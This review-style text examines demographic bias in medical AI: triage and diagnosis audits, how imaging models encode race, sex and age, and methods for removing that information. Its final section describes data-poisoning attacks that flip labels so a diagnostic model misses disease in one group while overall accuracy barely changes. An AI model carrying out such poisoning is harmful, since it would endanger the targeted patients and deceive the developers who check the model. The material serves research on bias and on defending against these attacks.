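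Keeling does not test the argument with an experiment, but the biography studies support part of it. In those studies, equalising the numbers of men and women had little effect, while deleting words that revealed gender narrowed the gaps.

### Counting diseases and groups in the training text

If a model's medical associations come from pre-training, they should resemble those in the text it was trained on. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-Care* using The Pile, a large public collection of English text. They counted how often each of 89 disease names appeared near words for each racial or gender group. They then took models from the Pythia and Mamba families, which were trained on The Pile alone, and measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America".

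This gave two rankings of the groups for each disease, one from the text and one from the model. US health surveys provided a third for 15 of the diseases. To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Five groups form ten pairs. If two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, τ is 0.6. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

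The models' rankings hardly correlated with real prevalence. They usually matched the text somewhat better, especially for gender, but the match was poor for race. In The Pile, Indigenous people ranked second from bottom for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost all of them. The paper's introduction says the models' associations align with the text, which overstates these results.

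The comparison with real prevalence is also flawed. The surveys give rates per 10,000 people, but the test sentences describe who the patients usually are. Most Americans with a disease may be White even if the rate is higher among Indigenous people, because the White population is far larger. A model could therefore be right about the sentence and still score badly.

The counts depend on the method used. Chen and colleagues did not separate "white" as a race from phrases such as "white blood cells", and they found that White people were the most frequently mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 18 diseases in a different collection of text, found that words for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near disease names and words for White people made up 38%.

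Hansen and colleagues also compared their counts with the patients that GPT-4 described when asked for a typical case. Black patients with hypertension were slightly over-represented in the text and massively so in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were under-represented in the text but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Simple word counts therefore explain only part of what a model learns about disease and race. They may better predict whether it understands medical vocabulary. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models did better with clinical jargon that was more common in pre-training text, though much of the jargon in real notes was rare in that text.

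In *Cross-Care*, medical training did not correct the models' associations between demographic groups and diseases. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with further pre-training on medical text, ranked racial groups noticeably differently from the original Llama 2, but its rankings were no closer to real disease prevalence. Ordinary instruction tuning left Llama 2's racial rankings almost unchanged.

### Models raised on medical text

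The effect of medical text is hard to isolate by comparing finished models, because they differ in so many other ways. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* avoided this problem by training nine small models from scratch, one for each combination of three model designs and three text collections. One collection, HC4, covers healthcare and consists mostly of scientific articles, while the other two are general collections from the web. Each model was trained on 89 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

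They then took exam cases involving pain and wrote versions that mentioned the patient's ethnicity, sex or age, plus a neutral version that did not. Each group's score was the number of painkillers that became significantly more likely than in the neutral version, minus the number that became less likely.

Medical text changed the direction of the bias more than it reduced it. For Black patients, models trained on HC4 tended to raise the likelihood of prescribing painkillers, while models trained on web text tended to lower it. For elderly patients, the HC4 models lowered the likelihood of prescribing opioids and the web models raised it. The HC4 models also tended most strongly to raise prescribing when a case mentioned ethnicity, above all for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients. Two model designs trained on the same text could produce opposite results.

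It is hard to say which of these models would treat patients more fairly. Doctors often undertreat pain in Black patients, so a model that prescribes more for them might be correcting a bias or creating a new one. The score measures departure from a neutral version, not from the right treatment. It also counts all statistically significant changes in probability equally, however small. All nine models had fewer than 180 million weights, and the researchers suspect that larger models would be less sensitive to such details.

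The HC4 models were more neutral on a separate test of the tone of generated text, with no significant shift for either sex compared with Wikipedia. A developer who relied on that general test could have missed the differences in prescribing.

### Medical models beside their general versions

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, compared four medical models with general models from the same families. One test gave each model a diagnosis and measured the probability of common first names from eight groups, defined by sex and ethnicity. If s is a group's average probability and μ is the average across all groups, the score is the mean of

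|s − μ| ÷ μ.

If two groups are at 3% and 1%, μ is 2% and the score is 0.5. The researchers expected an unbiased model to score close to zero for diagnoses that can affect either sex.

A second test used 199 real hospital records of White men. The researchers changed the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance and checked whether the model found fewer of the recorded diagnoses. The last two columns of the table show the approximate share of these diagnoses each model found before any change, calculated from the published results.

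| General model → medical model | Name score: general | Name score: medical | Diagnoses found: general | Diagnoses found: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat → Meditron | 0.77 | 0.20 | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 2 Chat → Asclepius | 0.77 | 0.67 | 27% | 3% |
| Mistral Instruct → BioMistral | 0.29 | 0.32 | 23% | 20% |
| Llama 3 Instruct → OpenBioLLM | 0.36 | 0.55 | 34% | 5% |

Medical training lowered bias, as measured by the name score, in two cases and raised it in two. Chat training may account for part of the large fall for Meditron, which was built from plain Llama 2 but compared with Llama 2 Chat. The score also doesn't correct for names that a model assigns a higher probability in any sentence. Llama 2 Chat assigned male names a higher probability even for nearly every diagnosis that only women can have, which suggests a general skew toward male names rather than an association between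 gender and disease.

The researchers concluded from the second test that medical models are more sensitive to a patient's demographics. But three of the four medical models could hardly do the task. OpenBioLLM found about 5% of the diagnoses in the original records and almost none when the patient was changed to a woman or to a Black, Hispanic or Asian person. It may have failed to produce usable answers at all. Only BioMistral performed about as well as its general version, Mistral. Changing the patient to a woman lowered BioMistral's result by 4.3 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.5. None of the changes in this test was statistically significant.

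More recent medical models are far more capable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, adding a sentence about the patient's race and sex. The models changed 20.3% of their answers. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, was the most accurate and changed the fewest answers (16.0%), while OpenBioLLM changed the most. The researchers did not test the general version of either model. They also added an age of 45 when a question did not open with the patient's age, even in a case about a newborn, so some answers may have changed for good reason.

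### A triage model that changed its answers less

The clearest recent evidence that fine-tuning can reduce bias comes from emergency medicine. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases. Each model assigned cases a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (needs no tests or procedures).

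Each model first rated 352 real cases. The researchers then added one line to each case, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", left everything else unchanged and had the model rate it again. The 39 different lines covered race, language, insurance, housing, medical history, how the child arrived and how busy the department was. The prompt included an instruction to ignore nearly all such information.

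The change in a rating is

new level − original level.

A positive number means the model rated the child as less urgent after the line was added, which the researchers call an undertriage shift. A negative number means it rated the child as more urgent, an overtriage shift. Undertriage is usually more dangerous because a sick child waits longer. Both shifts are relative to the model's own first answer, so a shift may correct an earlier mistake.

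The researchers had fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, with adapters on about 117,000 case descriptions labelled with the urgency levels that nurses had assigned. The fine-tuned model changed its answer in 5.27% of tests, compared with 16.02% for the original. The rates published for individual lines average slightly higher, about 6% and 20%, but the ratio is similar.

Medical models were not consistently steadier than general ones. One version of MedGemma 27B changed its answer in 41% of tests, although a MedGemma 27B model had been the steadiest in the exam-question study. MedLLaMA2 changed about 11% of its answers when the added line concerned race or language, compared with 19% for the original Qwen. The researchers dropped a tenth model, also medical, because it rarely gave the same answer twice. They did not test the general models that these medical models came from, so only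 the Qwen pair gives direct evidence of the effect of further training.

### Steadier answers and fairer ones

The headline figure counts every change in urgency, including changes after lines such as "English" or "stable permanent housing". Bias between groups means more specifically that a model rates a child as less urgent with one line than with its counterpart. As a rough check for this in the published results, the table shows the percentage of cases that became more urgent minus the percentage that became less urgent.

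| Added line | Original Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| Black | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Speaks English | −9.4 | −2.8 |
| Needs an interpreter | +8.2 | −2.0 |
| Commercial insurance | −17.0 | −6.8 |
| No insurance | −9.4 | −2.3 |
| Stable housing | −17.6 | −2.3 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | +13.1 | +1.4 |

The original model changed 16% of its answers when told that a child was White and 19% when told that a child was Black, but the net effect was nearly the same for both. On this measure the model was unstable but not racially biased, so fine-tuning had little racial bias to remove. Fine-tuning shrank the difference by language from about 18 points to 1 and the difference by housing from about 31 points to 4. In both cases, the original model had rated the disadvantaged child as more urgent. The difference by insurance shrank less, from about 8 points to 5.

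Aljohani and colleagues also added signs of serious illness, to check that the models weren't simply giving every child the same urgency level. When the added line described a child having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case and the original model did so in 86%. For severe pain, the figures were 90% and 64%. The fine-tuned model was clearly still responding to the added lines.

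The model may still have learned to ignore only unfamiliar details. Seizures and pain are common in triage notes. The fields listed for the hospital data include symptoms, age, vital signs and medical history, but not race, language or insurance. If the training cases never mentioned these, the model had no chance to learn to link them to urgency. Its steadiness would then be due to what the data left out, and the same method might give a different result at a hospital that recorded insurance in every case.

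However, an unfamiliar line about a busy night or weekend did change 13% of the model's answers, mostly towards lower urgency. Adding an irrelevant line as a control, such as the colour of the waiting room, would show how much of each effect comes from adding any text at all.

The researchers repeated the audit on 245 cases written in the style of the triage handbook and got similar results. They describe these cases as external, but the fine-tuning data also included 245 handbook-style cases. If the two sets are the same, the second test is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

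A more serious problem is that the nurses' labels may be biased. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies that found differences in triage by race, language and insurance, and acknowledge that their model may inherit such bias. Suppose nurses tend to underrate how urgently children need care when their parents need an interpreter, and that the notes on these children are shorter because taking a history is harder. A model trained on those ratings could learn to treat short notes as less urgent. Adding "Requires interpreter" to another child's detailed note would not change the model's rating, so the model would pass the test. Comparing its ratings with the nurses' would not reveal the bias either.

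Fine-tuning on medical cases does not reduce bias by itself, since researchers have used the same kind of training to plant biases in a clinical model. The content of the cases and their labels probably matters more than whether the cases are medical.

### Checking answers against what happened to patients

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with patients' outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one triage audit of this kind, which found that mentioning homelessness, substance use, age, psychiatric history or frequent visits led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Another audit in the same review found that changing a patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers in five commercial models. A high rate of changed answers may therefore include many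 harmless changes, and an audit limited to race and sex could miss the patient details that lead to harmful ones.

To find out what medical training does, researchers would need to train several copies of one general model. One copy would continue pre-training on medical text. Two more would learn triage from the same cases, one using nurses' ratings and the other using levels based on what each child turned out to need, such as intensive care within a few hours. Another would train for just as long on a non-medical task, to check whether further training of any kind makes answers steadier. Researchers would also need to train a second version of each triage copy on cases that mention race, language and insurance.

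The researchers would then run every copy, and the original model, on real notes from children who turned out to be seriously ill, and compare how often each one underrated the illness in each group. Outcomes are also biased, because a child whom staff overlook may never reach intensive care. Clinicians would therefore have to review a sample of the records without knowing the child's background. If a model underrates about 10% of seriously ill children, the test would need about 1,700 seriously ill children in each group to measure the difference between two groups to within 2 percentage points.

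If the copy trained on nurses' ratings changed its answers less often than the original but still underrated more of the seriously ill children in one group than in another, its consistency would not be evidence of fairness. If the copy trained on outcomes had a smaller gap between groups, the nurses' ratings would be the likely cause. If both copies had the same gap as the original model, the cause would more likely be pre-training or the notes themselves.

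## Does a model that can detect race, sex or age use it?

A model can predict a patient's sex, age and often race from a chest X-ray alone. Researchers say a model encodes a characteristic if its features predict it better than chance. The features of Google's chest X-ray model, for instance, differ between men and women.

Some researchers warn that if a pre-trained model already separates Black patients from White patients, fine-tuning on skewed data can easily teach it to use race as a shortcut. Others reply that hearts, bones and retinas change with age and differ between the sexes, and that some diseases are more common in some groups. They argue that any model that reads the images well will therefore encode race, sex and age, whether or not its diagnoses depend on them.

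### Reading race from medical images

The warning draws heavily on *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally thought impossible. In three collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it remained high on images from other hospitals. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

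The researchers could not find out what the networks were detecting. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of an X-ray. They could also do so from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Removing information about race from the images therefore looks very hard.

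Race is easier to detect in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across hospitals but did much worse on race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race. Their success shows that the images contain this information, but a network trained to find pneumonia might never extract it. They acknowledged that they had not found any new racial disparities, and based their warning on earlier studies that had. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* instead describes models trained to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. The models' frozen features also predicted age, race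 and sex, but this does not show whether the diagnoses depend on that information.

### Wider gaps than radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examines both how one model, CheXzero, encodes patient demographics and how its errors differ between groups. CheXzero learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without diagnosis labels. To get a diagnosis, the researchers checked which of two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", better matched an X-ray. They tested the model on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

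On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the model was at least roughly as accurate as three radiologists, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. The published p-values for this comparison go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images cannot support. They probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as new data. The model's larger gaps may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than it appears from these p-values.

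On MIMIC-CXR, the model classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black, or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. It classified healthy patients in the same groups as sick less often. As with the classifiers trained on hospital notes, a single threshold for all patients could produce this pattern if disease is less common in these groups.

The researchers then trained a last layer to predict demographics from CheXzero's frozen features and compared it with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays. Its AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for being aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for being Black and 0.83 for being a Black woman. The radiologists identified sex fairly well, age much less well and race barely better than chance. The comparison favoured the last layer, which learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. More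 importantly, the researchers suggest that CheXzero's encoding of demographics might have caused the missed diagnoses, but they did not test this.

### Why an accurate model may need the information

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind the reply to the warning. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and someone alters a model so that its features have the same distribution in both sexes. Any classifier that uses those features with a shared threshold will flag the same share of men as of women. If it flags 10% of each, it misses at least half of the sick men. If it flags 20% of each, at least 10% of the women get a false alarm. Whatever share it flags, the error rates for the two sexes add up to at least 10 percentage points, the difference in how common the disease is.

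A milder requirement is that the features have the same distribution in sick men as in sick women, and in healthy men as in healthy women. The model can then still reflect that more men are ill, and its false negative and false positive rates are the same for both sexes. But if one sex tends to be diagnosed at a later stage, the features can't reflect that difference in severity.

Parikh and colleagues tried both on CheXpert, after discarding half of the women's positive cases to exaggerate the difference between the sexes. These are the results for fluid in the lungs:

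| | Ordinary training | Features matched overall | Features matched among sick and among healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the disease | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUC for reading sex from the features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates between the sexes | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Gap in how far average predicted risk is from the true rate | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |

According to the paper's subtitle, removing demographic information can create new bias. The last row supports this, because the predicted risks became much less trustworthy for one sex relative to the other, although the gap in error rates halved. The clearest harm to error rates came from data without images, where the gap in one Dutch dataset rose from 5 to 31 points. The X-ray results may look better partly because the method removed only some of the information about sex. Parikh and colleagues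 also concede that ordinary training encoded more demographic information than accurate diagnosis required, which is close to what the other side fears.

### Removing the information

In 2023, Glocker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes. A common approach is to remove the information and see what changes.

Suppose each image has two features, and the average features of men and women differ along the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The new features are

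x′ = x − (x·d)d.

For a patient with features x = (5, 5), x·d is 7, so x′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). After this step, the average man and the average woman have the same features. The researcher then retrains the last layer on the new features. If AUC falls, the old last layer relied on information in the removed direction. If the fairness gap shrinks, that information contributed to the gap.

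In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They removed 24 characteristics, one at a time, from the frozen features of six models and measured the average fall in AUC across ten findings, such as an enlarged heart.

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
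|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Black or White race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

How easily a model's features revealed a characteristic poorly predicted how much the last layer depended on it. The strength of the link between the characteristic and the finding in the data was a much better predictor, explaining about half of the variation in that dependence. Age was both easy to detect and linked to many findings, and removing it lowered performance by 0.012.

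Removing race barely changed the racial gap either. The average difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which are related to race in these data, widened it to 0.079. Some of this gap is probably noise, because the four groups had nearly the same average AUC across all findings.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found a different result on CheXpert. Sex, race and age were removed together from two models' features, and the study measured how often each model classified sick patients as healthy. With BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before removal, and 5.4 points higher after. With Rad-DINO, the difference fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Overall AUC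 fell by 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for Rad-DINO. The difference between Black and White patients also shrank with BiomedCLIP, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the confidence interval included zero.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues looked for changes in AUC gaps, while Askari and Golnari measured errors at a shared threshold. Removing age could raise young patients' disease scores, and so reduce missed disease, without changing the AUC within that group. But Askari and Golnari removed three characteristics at once, so their figures do not show that age alone was responsible.

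Both studies removed only the information that a weighted sum of the features can detect. Afterwards, a small neural network could still predict sex from the features almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 in Kim and colleagues' study and 0.99 for Rad-DINO in the other. So if the removal has a small effect, it shows that a simple last layer hardly used the information, but a more flexible classifier might still use it.

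### Matching patients on age and sex

A fall in AUC after removing an attribute is also ambiguous. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased. Or the signs of glaucoma may resemble the signs of age, so removing the signs of age also removes some signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first explanation a shortcut and the second an overlap, and designs a test to tell them apart.

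The test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age, so age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within a pair. If the model used age and sex only as a shortcut, removing that information should not lower its performance on these patients, but if signs of the disease overlap with signs of age or sex in the image itself, performance should still drop.

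Removing any two directions from the features can cost a little accuracy. Sharma therefore also gave each patient the age and sex of another patient at random, removed the directions calculated from those false details, and subtracted the average cost:

excess cost = cost of removing real age and sex − average cost of removing shuffled age and sex.

Both losses were measured on the matched patients, and Sharma averaged the result over 20 different pairings. The study covered glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs and two conditions on chest X-rays, with three foundation models for each. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations. The table shows one model for each condition.

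| Condition and model | Cost, all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma in ODIR-5K, RETFound | 0.022 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma in PAPILA, DINOv2 | 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, DINOv2-B | 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The largest performance loss was on PAPILA, a small collection whose healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, and it disappeared after matching on age. In four of the 12 combinations, a small loss remained after age matching, which someone who stopped there would have attributed to biology. Matching on sex as well removed it. Sharma concludes that a shortcut is the best explanation in every case.

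Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. Younger healthy patients were chosen for ODIR-5K to strengthen the link between age and glaucoma. This raised RETFound's performance loss on all patients from 0.030 to 0.058 but left the age-matched excess about the same, so this kind of link does not affect the test.

The test is less good at finding overlaps. When Sharma altered RETFound's features so that diseased eyes looked slightly older, the performance loss on all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the excess was only 0.004. Sharma considers an excess reliable only if it is at least 0.005, because false alarms reached that size. A real overlap could therefore account for much of the original 0.022 without the test detecting it. The conclusion is firmer for chest X-rays, where an artificial overlap that raised the loss from 0.023 to 0.048 gave an excess of 0.010. It is weakest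 for PAPILA, which had only 79 matched pairs, too few to also match on sex.

Using age as a shortcut can improve accuracy if older people in the hospital's own population have more glaucoma, as Parikh and colleagues' argument implies. It does harm when the link between age and glaucoma is specific to the training data, as in PAPILA, or when it causes false alarms for healthy older patients. An ophthalmologist reviewed healthy PAPILA eyes without knowing the glaucoma scores RETFound had given them. The ten highest-scoring eyes belonged to patients who were, on average, 15 years older than those with the ten lowest-scoring eyes. The hollow in the centre of the optic disc, which widens in glaucoma, took up a similar share of the disc in both groups. The ophthalmologist judged four of the high-scoring eyes and one of the low-scoring eyes suspicious, a difference that could be due to chance. The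 photographs of the high-scoring eyes were also of poorer quality, which may have affected the scores.

As in Kim and colleagues' study, how strongly a model encoded an attribute did not predict how much the model relied on it. On PAPILA, RETFound's features predicted age much more accurately than DINOv2's did, but removing age and sex information reduced DINOv2's performance more than RETFound's.

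### Changing a patient's sex inside a language model

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed demographic information while a language model was working, rather than removing it. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct, which exaggerates real differences between groups. When they asked it to describe typical patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% in reality.

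They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded its internal activity at the word "Male". They then asked it to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis and, at the name of the disease, replaced the activity in one middle layer with the recorded activity. This had no effect at normal strength, but at double strength the model described every patient as a man, and the text remained fluent. Activity recorded from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer also worked. It even changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries, so the model seems to use much the same internal signal for sex inside and outside medicine. The model's representation of race was spread over more layers and was harder to change.

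To see whether these signals affect clinical judgements, they took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. To test sex, they removed the gendered words and inserted either the male or the female signal. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female signal. In a similar test of race, it answered yes about 8 points more often with the signal for a Black patient than for a White one, though the gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. The signals also slightly changed how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis, but that test used only one case for sex and one for race.

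This is the most direct evidence among these studies that the signal can change the model's answers, because the summary stayed the same and only the inserted signal differed. The researchers inserted the signal at double strength, so the result doesn't show how much the answers depend on it in ordinary use. It also doesn't show which answers were wrong, because doctors diagnose depression more often in women and the study did not check what happened to the patients.

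### What happens after fine-tuning

Almost all of this evidence comes from frozen features or from a single finished model. Sharma also fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks, three times on each retinal collection. Sharma measured dependence on age by the correlation between age and glaucoma score among eyes without glaucoma, and by the fall in AUC when the test set contained only age-matched eyes.

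| Collection | Model | AUC | Correlation with age | Fall in AUC after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Frozen | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| PAPILA | Fine-tuned | 0.83–0.84 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.10–0.11 |
| ODIR-5K | Frozen | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ODIR-5K | Fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning made the model depend far more on age but barely changed its overall accuracy, so a developer tracking only the AUC would have missed the shift. On ODIR-5K, accuracy rose a lot, and the gain held among patients of the same age. These results support a qualified version of the warning, that fine-tuning built on the model's age information where it helped predict the diagnosis. The two datasets differ in both size and how strongly age correlates with diagnosis, so either could explain the different results.

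The experiment also cannot show whether the age information already in RETFound mattered, because the network could have learned to recognise age during fine-tuning. Doing so would have helped it predict the labels in PAPILA. Testing this would require pre-trained models that differ mainly in how strongly they encode age. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* offers a way to make them. The method trains a diagnostic model on a second task that strengthens or weakens its encoding of a characteristic, then checks whether the model's fairness changes as the encoding does.

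Researchers could prepare several copies of a foundation model in this way and fully fine-tune each on two datasets of equal size, one with age tied to the disease and one without. They would then compare errors among patients of the same age and sex, and alter the age signal inside each fine-tuned model, at the strength it has in real images, to see whether the diagnosis changes. The second task could also make a copy worse at reading images in general, so the copies would need to be about equally accurate before fine-tuning. If the copies that began with little age information still depended on age as much as the others, removing that information from the foundation model would not have helped.

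## Deliberately biasing a diagnostic model through its training data

Someone who can change a diagnostic model's training data can make the model miss more disease in one group of patients while barely changing its overall performance. Tampering with training data is called data poisoning.

Most research on poisoning has studied attacks on accuracy, which aim to make a model worse for everyone. A developer would probably notice such an attack, because developers usually check overall accuracy first. An attack on fairness aims to harm one group while keeping overall accuracy steady. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the two in separate categories and cites one fairness attack that sharply widened the differences between groups without lowering overall accuracy.

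Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 80 are under 20, and a model finds 80% of the cases at every age. If tampering lowers this to 50% for the under-20s, the model misses 24 more cases and its overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 77.6%. If the test set also has 4,000 healthy patients, overall accuracy falls by about half a percentage point. The same drop in a group with 500 of the cases would lower overall sensitivity to 65%, which a developer would be much more likely to notice.

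### Early attacks on fairness

The early studies used simple models and tables of personal data rather than medical images. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, poisoned models that predict whether a person released from jail will be rearrested within two years. They used COMPAS, a dataset of about 6,000 offenders in Florida that is common in fairness research. The attack made the models' predictions more unequal between groups and had a more modest effect on accuracy. An attack designed to lower accuracy affected fairness much less. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, found the same contrast on data about crime, credit and drug use.

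The attacker did not need to know the exact model. Solans and colleagues also designed attacks against a substitute model and tried them on the real one. The attacks still increased unfairness, but once the poisoned records exceeded about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy fell sharply.

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that using a fairness constraint to prevent such attacks can backfire. A fairness constraint limits the difference in error rates between groups on the training data. Their attacker wanted to lower accuracy, not fairness, and added records equal to 10% of the clean COMPAS data. In the version shown here, the attacker could choose which records to add but could not change their labels. The table gives the gap between Black and White people on test data, measured as the larger of the differences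 in false negative and false positive rates.

| Largest gap allowed in training | No attack | Attack designed for ordinary models | Attack designed for constrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 points | 26 points | not reported |
| 10 points | 11 points | 19 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 6 points | 30 points | 37 points |
| 0 points | 7 points | 27 points | 53 points |

The constraint makes a model give small groups more weight, so a few records can have a large influence. For example, 25 records added to a subgroup of 50 in a dataset of 1,000 people would make up 2.4% of the data but a third of the subgroup. Equalising the error rates then makes the model less accurate on the larger group.

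Under the attack designed for ordinary models, the strictly constrained models had gaps only slightly larger than the unconstrained model's, and results varied by 7 or 8 points between runs. The extra vulnerability is therefore clearest when the attacker takes the constraint into account. Chang and colleagues also removed the hardest cases from the clean data, so the figures might differ on ordinary data.

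Newer attacks can cause larger gaps, but their strongest versions also reduce accuracy enough that most developers would notice. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested one on the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues, using four types of simple model. Their abstract says the attack reduces accuracy about as much as earlier attacks or only slightly more. But with equal numbers of poisoned and clean records, accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and by more than 18 points in 11 of the 12 tests. The gap in error rates between men and women grew by 16 to 83 points. Chan and Tong acknowledge that the attack can go unnoticed only if nobody is monitoring fairness for the targeted group.

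### Altering pneumonia labels

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked the fairness of a medical model. They took 26,684 chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for signs of pneumonia, kept 5,520 for testing, and used the rest to fine-tune DenseNet121, a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

In each experiment, the researchers picked one group of patients and changed the labels on some of its pneumonia cases to "no finding". The 17 overlapping groups were men, women, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age band. The share of altered labels was 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They did not change the test labels.

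Altering three quarters of the labels significantly raised the false negative rate for both women and patients under 20, without significantly changing overall performance in either case. The under-20s' false negative rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate when half of their pneumonia labels were wrong, but 5 points above it when three quarters were.

Harm to patients aged 40 to 60 was harder to hide. They supplied 44% of the training images, and the model's overall performance also changed significantly in two of the three comparisons where their false negative rate did. Women also supplied 44%, but surprisingly, overall performance showed no significant change when they were the target. The researchers chose a new threshold for each network, and a lower threshold may have caught more of the men's cases, offsetting those missed in women. The overall false negative rate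 may also have risen too little for the test to detect.

### The vulnerability score

To compare the groups, Kulkarni and colleagues summarised each experiment in a vulnerability score. For each share r of altered labels, from 0 to 1, they calculated

gap = group's false negative rate − overall false negative rate

and fitted a logistic curve,

gap ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βr)).

A positive score (β) means the gap grows as the share of altered labels rises. The table gives β for each group when it was the target, on the original test images and on two outside collections.

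| Targeted group | Original test images | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The bias carried over to the outside collections for both sexes and for the age bands between 20 and 80. It did not carry over for the under-20s, probably because those collections contain no children. The network may have linked the false labels to how a child's chest looks, so the bias would not affect patients aged 18 or 19.

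The harm could also spread beyond the targeted group. In slides about the study, Kulkarni and colleagues report that targeting patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those over 80, but the test set included only 50 images from the older group, too few for firm conclusions.

The ranking of men and women is not reliable. Women scored higher with DenseNet121, but men scored higher with two other networks (4.31 to 3.70 and 5.48 to 3.46). The published tables give no margins of error.

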